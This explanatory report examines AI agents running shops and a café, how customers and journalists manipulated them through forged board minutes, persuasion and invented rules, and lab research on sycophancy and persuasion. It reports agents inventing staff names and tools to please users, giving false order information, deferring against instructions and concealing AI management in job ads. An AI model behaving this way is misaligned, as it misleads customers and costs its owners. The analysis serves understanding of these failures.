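Stern doesn't mention any of the four confirming the meeting. Unless one did, the agents received no new reason to believe the minutes between rejecting them and obeying them. Their failure differs from Claudius's mistake with the invented compliance rule because they had recognised the forgery and worked out what proof to ask for, but then stopped insisting on it.

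The proof would have been weak because all four possible witnesses worked in the newsroom, where free snacks were popular. One was a Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had made up the compliance rule, and another was a Joanna, presumably Stern. It would have been safer to ask Andon Labs, which had set up the business and could say whether it had a board, though Seymour would still have had to wait for the answer.

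### How the crowds differed

Customers at each site attacked using skills they already had. At one of the technology companies, people spotted a flaw in how Slack identified users. In the newsroom, Long drew on what Stern calls a deep knowledge of corporate coups and boardroom power plays. A test designer who had never covered a takeover might not think of using a board resolution to suspend the manager's authority.

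None of them stood to gain much in goods. The prizes were snacks and the occasional novelty, plus one PlayStation that was later returned. The newsroom also wanted a story, and a well-behaved agent would have made a dull video. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), one of the hosts describes Stern's video of the trial as an attempt to jailbreak the machine, and Stern says her new company will keep doing stunts. Nobody had much to lose either, because the owner had invited people in these offices to try to trick the agent. A customer who forged board minutes to empty a real shop could expect the police to get involved.

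People in both the offices and the newsroom also learned from each other, because the agents did business in shared channels. Ben's purchase of 1,000 credits applied Mark's idea on a larger scale. In the newsroom, Stern writes, people worked in small groups and collectively tried to outsmart Claudius. Customers had practised on the previous model for a week before Sonnet 4.5 took over, so Sonnet 4.5 faced a harder test.

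Bystanders at Anthropic sometimes intervened. Colleagues stopped the onion contract and the hiring of a security guard, and Craig spoke up during the Happy Hour. Stern describes no one in the newsroom intervening, even though she could read the private chat between Claudius and Seymour while the coup was under way.

The timing allows a rough comparison between Anthropic's staff and the newsroom's journalists. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that six months after its installation, the Anthropic machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". That would be the autumn of 2025, shortly before the newsroom trial. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared across its shops during the second phase, though the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. With the same model and the same kind of manager, the shop was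 mostly avoiding losses in Anthropic's offices and giving everything away in the newsroom. The office shop also had a long history and a profitable line in custom merchandise, and Petersson's account may be favourable because he sells these systems. But Anthropic's staff had by then lost interest in tricking the agent, while the journalists had just started. Some of the calm at Anthropic was therefore probably due to its customers, and the same software would not have reproduced that part elsewhere.

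### What playful customers can show about ordinary trade

These crowds provide almost no evidence of how often ordinary customers would try to cheat an AI shopkeeper, because people joined the chat out of curiosity and many were looking for a way to break the AI. The founders had ruled out a public place for their first site because people would probably vandalise the machine, Petersson told Latent Space. The customers they got treated the machine well but were relentless in trying to break the AI that ran it.

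In Stern's account, only two of the nearly 70 journalists brought the newsroom shop's prices down to zero. The others may have made only ordinary requests, such as asking for beef sticks. When one customer talks a human shop assistant into a discount, the next customer usually still pays full price, but Claudius changed the price for everyone. The damage therefore depended more on its most determined customer than on the average one. If one customer in 1,000 is as persistent as Long, a shop that serves 200 people a day will meet such a customer about every five days.

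Most shoppers would not send 140 messages for a free bag of crisps. Long was at work, and making Claudius give way was part of the fun. The same effort might be worthwhile for a laptop. The newsroom case shows what a persistent person can get out of the agent, but a shopkeeper would have to judge separately how many people would find it worth their time.

Some of Andon Labs' less dramatic cases tell us more about ordinary trade, because nobody in them was playing a trick. At one point several customers wanted refunds, which only the company's staff could process, and the staff were slow to respond. After more than 30 minutes, the manager agent was writing to itself about a nuclear payment apocalypse and filling its task list with useless entries in the same style. The agents also sometimes gave customers false information about their special orders. Andon Labs thinks this was mostly unintentional,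 because the agent had lost track of the facts or forgotten to check them. Any shop gets refund requests and questions about late parcels, so these failures would also happen at a site where every customer was honest.

Agents also made things up in response to plain questions. Petersson posed as a customer who feared that prices favoured the host company's staff, and asked an agent running on a small OpenAI model who made sure prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team, and when he asked for names, it invented four. GPT-5 told Backlund that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a tool that did not exist. It kept describing the tool under questioning, and when threatened with shutdown, it only offered to stop using the tool. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, an agent made something up to please the person asking. The founders knew what tools and colleagues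 their agents had, but an ordinary customer would probably have believed both answers.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its account of the shop's second phase. It says Claudius had become much better at good-faith business, such as finding goods and setting prices that left a margin, but its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for adversarial testers. The newsroom results fit this description, but they can't confirm the improvement in good-faith business because Stern reports hardly any ordinary sales.

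### Red teaming or failure

Stern saw the trial as a complete disaster. Anthropic's Logan Graham told her the journalists were the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen, and treated each failure as something to fix. The trial gave Anthropic the test it had wanted for Claudius, in an adversarial setting it did not control. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is closer to Stern's view. It classes the trials as an incident because the agent's pricing and sales decisions led directly to a financial loss.

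Much of the disagreement is about what the trial was for. It failed as a shop, going bankrupt in three weeks despite having a captive market. It was worth the money as red teaming, but it was less original than Graham's praise suggests, because Anthropic already knew from its own office that customers could talk Claudius into discounts and free goods. Anthropic learned from the forged minutes that a manager agent could demand proof of a claim and then give in without it.

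Graham also mentioned that this Claudius had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers its users, so other Claude models might have behaved differently. But that difference doesn't explain much of Claudius's behavior, because the journalists mostly wanted lower prices, and a filter against dangerous requests would not obviously block a request for free crisps.

It is harder to accept his claim that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. The newsroom trial included an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and both it and Sonnet 4.5 ended up giving everything away. Sonnet 4.5 did spot the forgery and hold out for a while against customers who had a week's practice, but Stern doesn't say how long. Nobody ran the two versions side by side with journalists who were new to both.

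## Shops open to the public and the employees who work for an AI manager

Members of the public were tricking company chatbots before any AI agent ran a shop. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with everything the customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for a dollar. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer never handed over a car and soon took the chatbot down.

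After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him, though he wasn't trying to trick it, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

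Both chatbots could only write. Bakke needed a salesperson to honour the offer, and Moffatt needed a tribunal to make the airline pay for its chatbot's false statement. An agent that controls prices, payments or bookings can carry out a bad decision itself, and people may only find out afterwards. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* mentions a recent Australian case in which an agent removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the gym's software let it.

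### A boutique in Cow Hollow

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Unlike Claudius, Luna can see part of its shop through security cameras.

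Several models have run the shop. SFist (2026) reports that it opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would switch to better models as these came out. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, and on Claude Fable 5 for at least part of July. A visitor's experience in April is therefore weak evidence of how the shop would treat a customer in August.

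Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, reports early losses of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

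The balance fell by $38,814. The lease costs $7,500 a month, so five months of rent would account for $37,500 of that. If Luna pays the rent from this account, sales must have covered nearly all the other costs, which seems unlikely for a shop that had to buy its first stock and pay for a mural. Andon Labs may be paying some of the bills separately. Some of the money is also tied up in unsold candles. The fall in the balance doesn't show that customers talked Luna into bad deals.

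How independently Luna works is also uncertain. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. But News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a guardrail system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions. When Luna breaks a rule, the system alerts Andon Labs, whose staff can step in over Slack. As in the offices, this oversight may have reduced some losses.

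### What customers ask for

Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired blue telephone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants who greet them and restock the shelves. Callers can't scroll up to see what discount the last customer got, so tricks should spread more slowly than they did on Slack. But Luna also has no channel where colleagues might warn it before it does something foolish.

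A staff member said that what customers did most consistently was barter and ask for discounts. The first customer asked for a discount in return for a video they might make about the shop. This partly supports Backlund's prediction that people would mess with any agent they could chat to, though most of what the staff member described is mild compared with forging a board resolution.

A human owner might well accept the offer of a video, because publicity could be worth far more to a new shop than a few dollars off. But the customer had said only that there might be a video, and Luna would have had no way to make sure one appeared once they left with the goods. A sensible reply would have been to offer to give the discount after the video appeared.

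There seems to be no public record of how often Luna granted requests like these or how large its discounts were, so it's impossible to tell how well it resisted them. The staff member's remark about what customers tried is one person's impression, without a count. Some people ask for discounts in any small shop, and nobody ran the same shop with a human on the telephone, so it's also impossible to tell how many more people ask because the seller is an AI.

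John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't accept cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo because no one had authorised it. The two customers then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to get the mugs, which arrived broken. Luna sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and sometimes didn't reply.

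Torous and Noorily had trouble paying for an ordinary purchase because the person in the shop lacked the authority to serve them and the agent that had it wasn't available. Any human shop assistant with a card reader could have served them in a minute. The journalists in the newsroom, by contrast, had spent weeks working out how to get goods without paying.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Employees can put pressure on an agent in ways that customers can't. They deal with it every day, they know things about the shop that it can't find out alone, and it can't open the shop without them. Luna depended on them the day after the opening, when it lost the staff rota and then emailed every employee asking for someone to come in.

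The staff may also be more typical people than the customers. Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. It rejected computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. It also preferred not to begin its job listings by mentioning that an AI ran the shop, because it thought this would "likely deter good applicants". This was not very candid, but it probably kept out some people who would have applied mainly to play with the AI. The staff were still in an unusual position, because Andon Labs, their legal employer, guarantees their pay.

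One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the messages at length. Luna had written an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to fewer hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and at first excused every late arrival. One Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

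On another day the employee said they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet between 10 and 11, and asked them not to speed. The employee clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, and the employee also bought personal snacks with the company card and ignored instructions.

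Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. It also asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning. It argued against dismissal for now because no earlier formal step was on file, but said it was ready to go further if Andon Labs thought it was underrating a reason to do so. Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record again and recommended dismissal.

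Pirate Wires (2026) reports that the AI manager left the dismissal to people, saying a conversation would be the best way to do it. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the AI's recommendation and carried it out. On 14 August the company announced what it believes is the first dismissal of a human by an AI boss.

The Next Web reports instead that Luna had spent months issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training. This is hard to reconcile with Luna's statement that it had no formal step on file. Andon Labs' staff may have given the warnings, or Luna may have given them informally and not recorded them.

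### Persuasion, memory or reluctance

The employee made very little effort to persuade Luna in the published messages. They said when they would arrive, and at least once they were wrong about that too. They didn't invent a rule or a sad story, as some of Claudius's customers had. Luna itself offered the excuse about the quiet hour. Andon Labs chose which messages to publish, so the employee may have argued harder elsewhere, but nothing in the record suggests that they needed to.

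Lost memory explains part of what happened, since Luna proposed a warning once it had found the handbook. But a manager doesn't need a handbook to see that being late for three shifts out of four is a problem. The policy also counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna was excusing them. Even an agent that remembered the rule perfectly might never have counted three unexcused late arrivals if it told the employee each morning that it was fine to be late.

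An incident in July also suggests that memory wasn't the whole problem. One morning an employee warned Luna of a 30-minute delay, sent no further message, and didn't open the shop until 91 minutes after the scheduled time. Luna, by then running on Fable 5, answered "no stress, get here safe" and logged the delay as "no issue". News Anyway places this after the dismissal. If that is right, Luna was still excusing lateness soon after recommending that someone be dismissed for it.

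Reluctance to confront people would fit both the tone of these replies and Luna's first recommendation, since a verbal warning sounds milder than the written one that the handbook allowed after three late arrivals. But Luna was blunt when the same employee messaged that they were heading out during a shift. It told them to stop, and to turn around if they had already left. The camera showed an empty shop with its door open. Andon Labs had approved the dismissal by then, though, which showed Luna that its superiors were unhappy with this employee too.

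A fourth explanation, that Luna mostly reacted to whatever was in front of it, seems to fit best. A kind reply is usually right when someone writes that they are running late, and a sharp one is right when the shop has no staff in it. Neither situation prompts the agent to add up the past month, and the problem was only visible in the total. Andon Labs similarly says that current agents can follow detailed instructions but don't reliably act on their own or remember earlier decisions.

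To the employee, this looks like having a lenient boss, and exploiting it takes no skill. Someone who sends a polite message each time can keep arriving late until a human asks the agent to check. The record doesn't show whether this employee had realized that.

Andon Labs influenced Luna more than the employee did. Its first request led Luna to propose a warning, and its claim about earlier conversations led Luna to recommend dismissal instead. The company was entitled to make that claim, which was presumably true, but Luna accepted it without any record of the conversations. Claudius had similarly accepted a customer's claim about an earlier discount. Luna's recommendation therefore doesn't show that it would have dismissed anyone on its own judgement, and Andon Labs acknowledged in its announcement that it had to remind Luna to act.

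The company also replayed the case with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision. The Star adds that weaker models were more hesitant. As the reports describe it, this test covers the dismissal but not the weeks of lateness before it. A model that decides sensibly when given the file and asked for a decision might still have let all 17 late arrivals pass.

A longer replay could help distinguish between the explanations. The testers would send several copies of a model the same 23 days of messages. One copy would always have the handbook in its context window, and another would have the handbook plus a running total of late arrivals each morning. If the copy with only the handbook issued a warning after the third late arrival, lost memory was the main problem. If only the copy with the total issued one, the agent had been failing to look back at earlier late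 arrivals. If the copy with both still excused every late arrival, it was avoiding confrontation.

Petersson said the experiment hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless than a human boss, or worse for the employee, and that a person would have fired this worker much earlier. He doesn't expect the leniency to last, because he thinks companies are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals. It may be specific to 2026 models, in which case future staff would need different ways to get around an AI manager.

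Employees disagree about what it is like to work for an AI. One of Luna's remaining employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about its failure to make the shop profitable. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found the experience nauseating. By Pirate Wires' count, Luna hired only three people before the dismissal, so one new employee could change the overall impression.

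### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the agent is called Mona. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job ad, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune.

The café's staff put more useful pressure on the agent, Mona. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first stocktaking week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café has no stove. The staff told it that they couldn't cook them. When Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes from going off by buying 22.5 kg of canned ones, for sandwiches that were supposed to contain fresh tomatoes.

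When the staff objected to the eggs, Mona looked for another way to use them instead of giving in. That would have been a good approach if it had had more knowledge of eggs. An agent that resists customers' tricks may also resist baristas who are right, and the two can look similar in a chat. The baristas could see the kitchen and Mona couldn't, so it should have given their word more weight than its own plan.

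The baristas later started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see the strangest things Mona has ordered. The baristas are teasing Mona, but the shelf costs the café nothing and they aren't trying to get anything out of the agent. In the account Willison quotes, Andon Labs doesn't describe customers or staff trying to trick Mona.

### Why people come in

Andon Market's customers chose to visit a shop that advertises its AI. A welcome sign described in Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reads "First AI run store!!!", and Andon Market's homepage lists its coverage in the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Someone who reads about Luna and visits to talk to it is more likely to test it than someone who needs a birthday card. Even the two customers who had trouble buying mugs were specialists in digital psychiatry.

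Publicity also affects which events get reported. Andon Labs sells its expertise in AI agents, so it gains when people talk about its shop, whether or not the shop makes money. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported the dismissal in a TIME exclusive on the day Andon Labs announced it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the shop has no clear purpose except as a marketing tool and admits that he is helping by writing about it. This doesn't make the late arrivals less real, but a day of ordinary sales would probably not be reported.

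By September the store may have had few sales of any kind. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report from the news site SFGate, which visited and found no customers. One visit proves little, but if people were coming out of curiosity, sales would fall as the novelty wore off.

Andon Labs announced in mid-September 2026 that it was opening its platform to others. If ordinary shopkeepers adopt it, agents like Luna will serve customers who came for the goods and may not care who runs the shop. But the shopkeepers will be risking their own money, and unlike Andon Labs, they will have little reason to tell anyone when a customer talks their agent into a bad deal.

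## Experiments on why people press machines and why models give way

Laboratory experiments randomly assign people to deal with a machine or a person, so they can show whether people treat an AI seller worse than a human one, which the deployments can't. Other experiments vary what people write to a model and count how often it gives in.

### Taking a machine's money

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The most revealing is the Trust game, which 403 people played once each. The first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A point was worth two cents, so the second player earned 60 cents more by taking the 100 points.

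When the trusting first player was a human, 75% of second players shared the money, but only 34% did when it was an AI. The AI copied the choices of earlier human players, so it was no less cooperative than they were. Participants shared less with the AI even though, before learning what the first player had done, 83% predicted that an AI would cooperate and 79% predicted that a human would.

The gap was smaller in two games where both players chose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying a cooperative partner, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. In Chicken, where betraying a cooperative partner also earns more but both players get nothing if both betray, the figures were 69% and 56%. In a fourth game, the Stag Hunt, players could finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up some of their own earnings. The gap there was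 only six points, with 86% cooperating with a human and 80% with an AI, which suggests that people cared more about earning money than about beating a machine.

The Trust result held up better than the Chicken result. Karpus and colleagues got the same result in Trust when they repeated it with different descriptions of the AI, including one in which its earnings went to an institution. In the repeat of Chicken, more people cooperated than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

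In the last experiment, the other player took a risk to help the participant, with no chance of gaining anything extra itself. Among participants helped by a human, 43% returned the favour, compared with 22% of those helped by an AI. People who kept everything felt less guilty if the other player was an AI. This comparison rests on only 100 decisions, but other experiments have found similar behaviour. *The art of compensation*, a paper on mixed teams of humans and machines, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people played more selfishly against computerised players.

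The second player in the Trust game is in a similar position to a customer whom Claudius has already offered an unreasonably low price. The experiment shows that Americans take such an offer more readily from a machine than from a person. It didn't test whether they would also work harder to get the offer from a machine, because the players could only press one of two buttons.

### When people hold back

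The effect also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan playing the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier. The researchers had predicted that the Japanese players would exploit the AI too, though possibly less. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there was practically no difference.

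The paper concludes that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. That is a little too strong, because samples of this size could miss a modest effect. The paper has better evidence that the gap in the Trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States. Japanese players who had exploited an AI afterwards rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who had done the same. All of the players took part before ChatGPT existed, against an AI that never wrote to them, and habits may have changed since.

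How people treat a machine also depends on who loses the money. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that studies differ widely in what they do with the machine's earnings and often in what they tell participants about them. In their experiment with 1,198 people, participants treated a machine much better when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. Claudius's customers were taking money from companies that had invited them to try. A shop with a visible owner might get gentler treatment, although in the repeated Trust game, having an institution collect the AI's earnings didn't help much.

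In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a human or a machine, and exchanged messages with it before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair language-model agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less with selfish agents and with agents that nearly always cooperated. An agent that gives everyone a discount is more like the agents that nearly always cooperated, so its generosity may encourage people to press it.

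### Lying to a machine

Players in these games can be selfish but have no chance to lie. Marketing researchers have studied dishonesty more directly, mostly by asking people to imagine themselves as customers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue from four studies that customers behave worse towards machines because they expect to feel less guilty (*AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*). Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) also found shoppers less willing to report a mistake to an AI checkout than to a human cashier (*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*).

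The newest paper, *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, July 2026), suggests a different explanation, that people restrain themselves when they feel judged and don't believe an AI can judge them. In a pilot, 94 British participants guessed how much a traveller would claim for lost luggage worth £500 when he could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They guessed he would claim £726 from a human employee and only slightly more, £807, from an AI.

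The main experiments asked people to imagine buying a laptop and mistakenly being given a discount that was £200 too large. In the first, with 128 participants, the intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 out of 7 when an AI had made the mistake and 4.74 when an employee had. In the third, with 196 participants, the averages were 4.94 and 4.46, a difference just short of statistical significance. When those participants had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the error, their choices did not differ significantly between the AI and the employee. The third experiment was designed mainly to test whether writing about a time when someone judged them would make people feel judged by the AI, and it did not.

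The second experiment, with 241 participants, also found a difference, but its published figures can't be right. The paper reports a mean of 6.56 with a standard deviation of 2.53 on what it describes as a seven-point scale, and answers that average so close to the top of the scale can't vary that much.

Another weakness of the laptop scenario is that the human employee answered personally and apologised for the customer's trouble, whereas the chatbot followed an automated protocol. The results of Espartel and colleagues could therefore reflect a real but modest tendency to cheat machines more, but they could also reflect participants returning the employee's kindness.

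The way a company presents its agent also seems to affect how people treat it. In *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters*, Lei and colleagues (2025) report a field study and four scenario experiments in which people behaved less ethically towards AI agents presented as servants than towards those presented as partners. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why the usual standards don't apply. Claudius probably came across as a servant, because it warmly thanked customers for suggestions that would harm its business.

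### How training for approval produces agreement

People willing to exploit a machine would do little damage if it refused. Language models agree readily, partly because of the training they receive after learning to predict text.

In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

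A slight preference among the raters can grow a lot in that last step, so the chatbot can learn flattery even if they never demand it. Suppose they prefer an agreeable answer to a blunt one 60% of the time. The formula then scores the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. In an idealised version of the training, the odds of the chatbot giving that answer rise by a factor of *e*^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot started out giving each answer half the time, it ends up giving the agreeable one about 98% of the time. Real training is messier, so the actual shift may differ.

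Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found in real data that answers matching the user's views were more likely to win the comparisons used to train models. They also tested how five chatbots responded when a user questioned their answers. The worst, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But some sycophancy was present before training on the reward model began, so approval can't be its only source.

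In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI changed other things in the same update, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that a company can make a model noticeably more sycophantic without intending to.

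Newer models are still sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A developer who trains on customer satisfaction therefore has to correct for customers' preference for sycophantic answers.

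In most of a chatbot's training conversations, the person writing is also the person it is supposed to help, so when that person asks for a shorter email, it should write one. In a shop, the customer writes the messages but the owner bears the cost, and the owner appears only in instructions the model received much earlier. A polite request for 20% off looks like the request for a shorter email, because nothing in the message shows that granting it takes money from someone else. Anthropic suspects this is why Claudius made decisions less like a business than like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

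### Ordinary persuasion

Customers also give reasons, and these can work even when the model has been trained to refuse. *Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. Each conversation asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The model complied with 33% of requests in the control conversations and 72% of those that used a persuasion technique.

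Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to something milder, worked best. It raised compliance with the drug request from about 1% to 100%, and with the insult request from about 19% to 100%. Claiming that a well-known expert, rather than someone unknown, had approved the drug request raised compliance from about 5% to 95%. Social proof, the claim that others were already doing it, raised compliance with that request to only about 18%.

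These techniques are close to what customers used on Claudius. A series of small concessions led to the renaming of its chief executive, and the forged board minutes appealed to authority. But the percentages don't carry over to a shop. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and the effects were weaker in a pilot with the full GPT-4o. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist both requests. A discount isn't forbidden in that way, so a customer may get one with less persuasion, or none.

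### Four explanations for the shop failures

If training for helpfulness is the main cause, agents should give in early, models from different companies should behave alike, and instructions should only partly help. The evidence from Andon Labs fits these predictions quite well. Andon Labs called all its agents very sycophantic, whether they ran on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and the agents gave discounts against instructions. The reminders about profit also helped, as they should if the agents had two competing aims and customers kept strengthening one of them. But helpfulness doesn't explain every failure, such as the missed Irn-Bru sale.

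If agents give way because their context window fills up, the pattern should be different, with an agent holding firm at first and giving way once its early instructions are buried or lost. The newsroom's first week fit this pattern. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) supports part of this explanation. It tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which first ran the office shop, and gave each the same task either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance fell by 39% on average when the task came in pieces.

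Those conversations were far too short to fill a context window, though, and nobody in them was trying to mislead the model. Long conversations seem to cause trouble well before memory runs out. *Vending-Bench*, a simulation by the founders of Andon Labs, found no clear link between when the context window filled up and when agents broke down. And Claudius gave many of its discounts at the first request. Memory is therefore a plausible cause of the slow collapses but a poor explanation for the quick giveaways. A simple test would be to show the customer's final message to a fresh copy of the agent that had only the instructions and the accounts. If the copy refused, the earlier conversation was what made the original agent give in.

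If weak scaffolding is the cause, even a capable model should fail where it lacks information or a required procedure, and supplying these should fix the failure. Anthropic thinks this is likely for the first phase, when Claudius lacked the tools to run a business properly, and the success of the forced price checks supports it. The $5 MacBook order also began with a flaw in the scaffolding. But in the newsroom shop, Sonnet 4.5 had better tools and a manager, and it obeyed the forged minutes even though it had correctly identified them as forged and so had the information it needed.

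The last and least convincing of the four explanations is that the Claudius in the newsroom had lighter safeguards. If they were the main cause, a standard model in the same shop would have resisted the pressure. No published experiment makes that comparison, but GPT-4o mini gave in to persuasion with its ordinary training in place, and Andon Labs saw the same eagerness to please in OpenAI models.

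Helpfulness training and weak scaffolding together account for most of the failures, and long conversations worsen the effects of both. An agent inclined to agree does more harm when it doesn't know what an item cost, but knowing the cost helps little if the agent agrees anyway. The deployments can't show how much the training and the scaffolding each contributed.

### One sitting and a few dollars

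The experiments on people were over in minutes. A player in the Trust game made one choice and couldn't return the next day with a better story. Participants who played ten rounds met a new partner each time, so they couldn't learn one agent's habits. Participants who faced a language model could write to it, but they didn't have weeks to do so, as Claudius's customers did.

The stakes were small or hypothetical. Players could win at most $2 in the Trust game, and nobody in the laptop scenario received £200. People might cheat more for a real laptop, or less if they feared being caught. An experiment that pays people in cents also can't measure how much someone like Katherine Long enjoys convincing a machine that it is Soviet.

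Participants also acted alone, whereas dozens of colleagues can read an office channel. That audience should restrain people if, as Espartel and colleagues argue, they hold back because they feel judged. But at Anthropic and in the newsroom, colleagues were more likely to be amused, and a successful trick earned credit with them.

The experiments on models have a similar limit. Each of the 28,000 persuasion conversations started afresh, so a technique that worked in one did not carry over to the next, whereas customers in a shared office channel could copy each other's tricks.

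## Simulated customers compared with real people

Several research groups have measured the gap between simulated and real customers by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with a language model playing the customer and once with a person. Their agents answer customer-service requests instead of running a shop, so the tasks are tamer than what Claudius faced. But the researchers could keep the agent and the tasks the same, which nobody did in the office shops.

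### A customer with a hidden goal

Most of these comparisons use a test called τ-bench or its successor. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in a fictional shop and 50 in a fictional airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent reads and changes these records through tools. The agent must also follow a written policy. For example, it can exchange items only from an order that has arrived, and only once per order.

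In each task, a language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer by following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt and sad today, but says very little.

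The two models write to each other until the simulated customer sends a stop signal. A program then compares the database with the one correct result. In Mei's case, the agent must have refunded the bottle to her credit card and changed nothing else, and its messages must include 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise.

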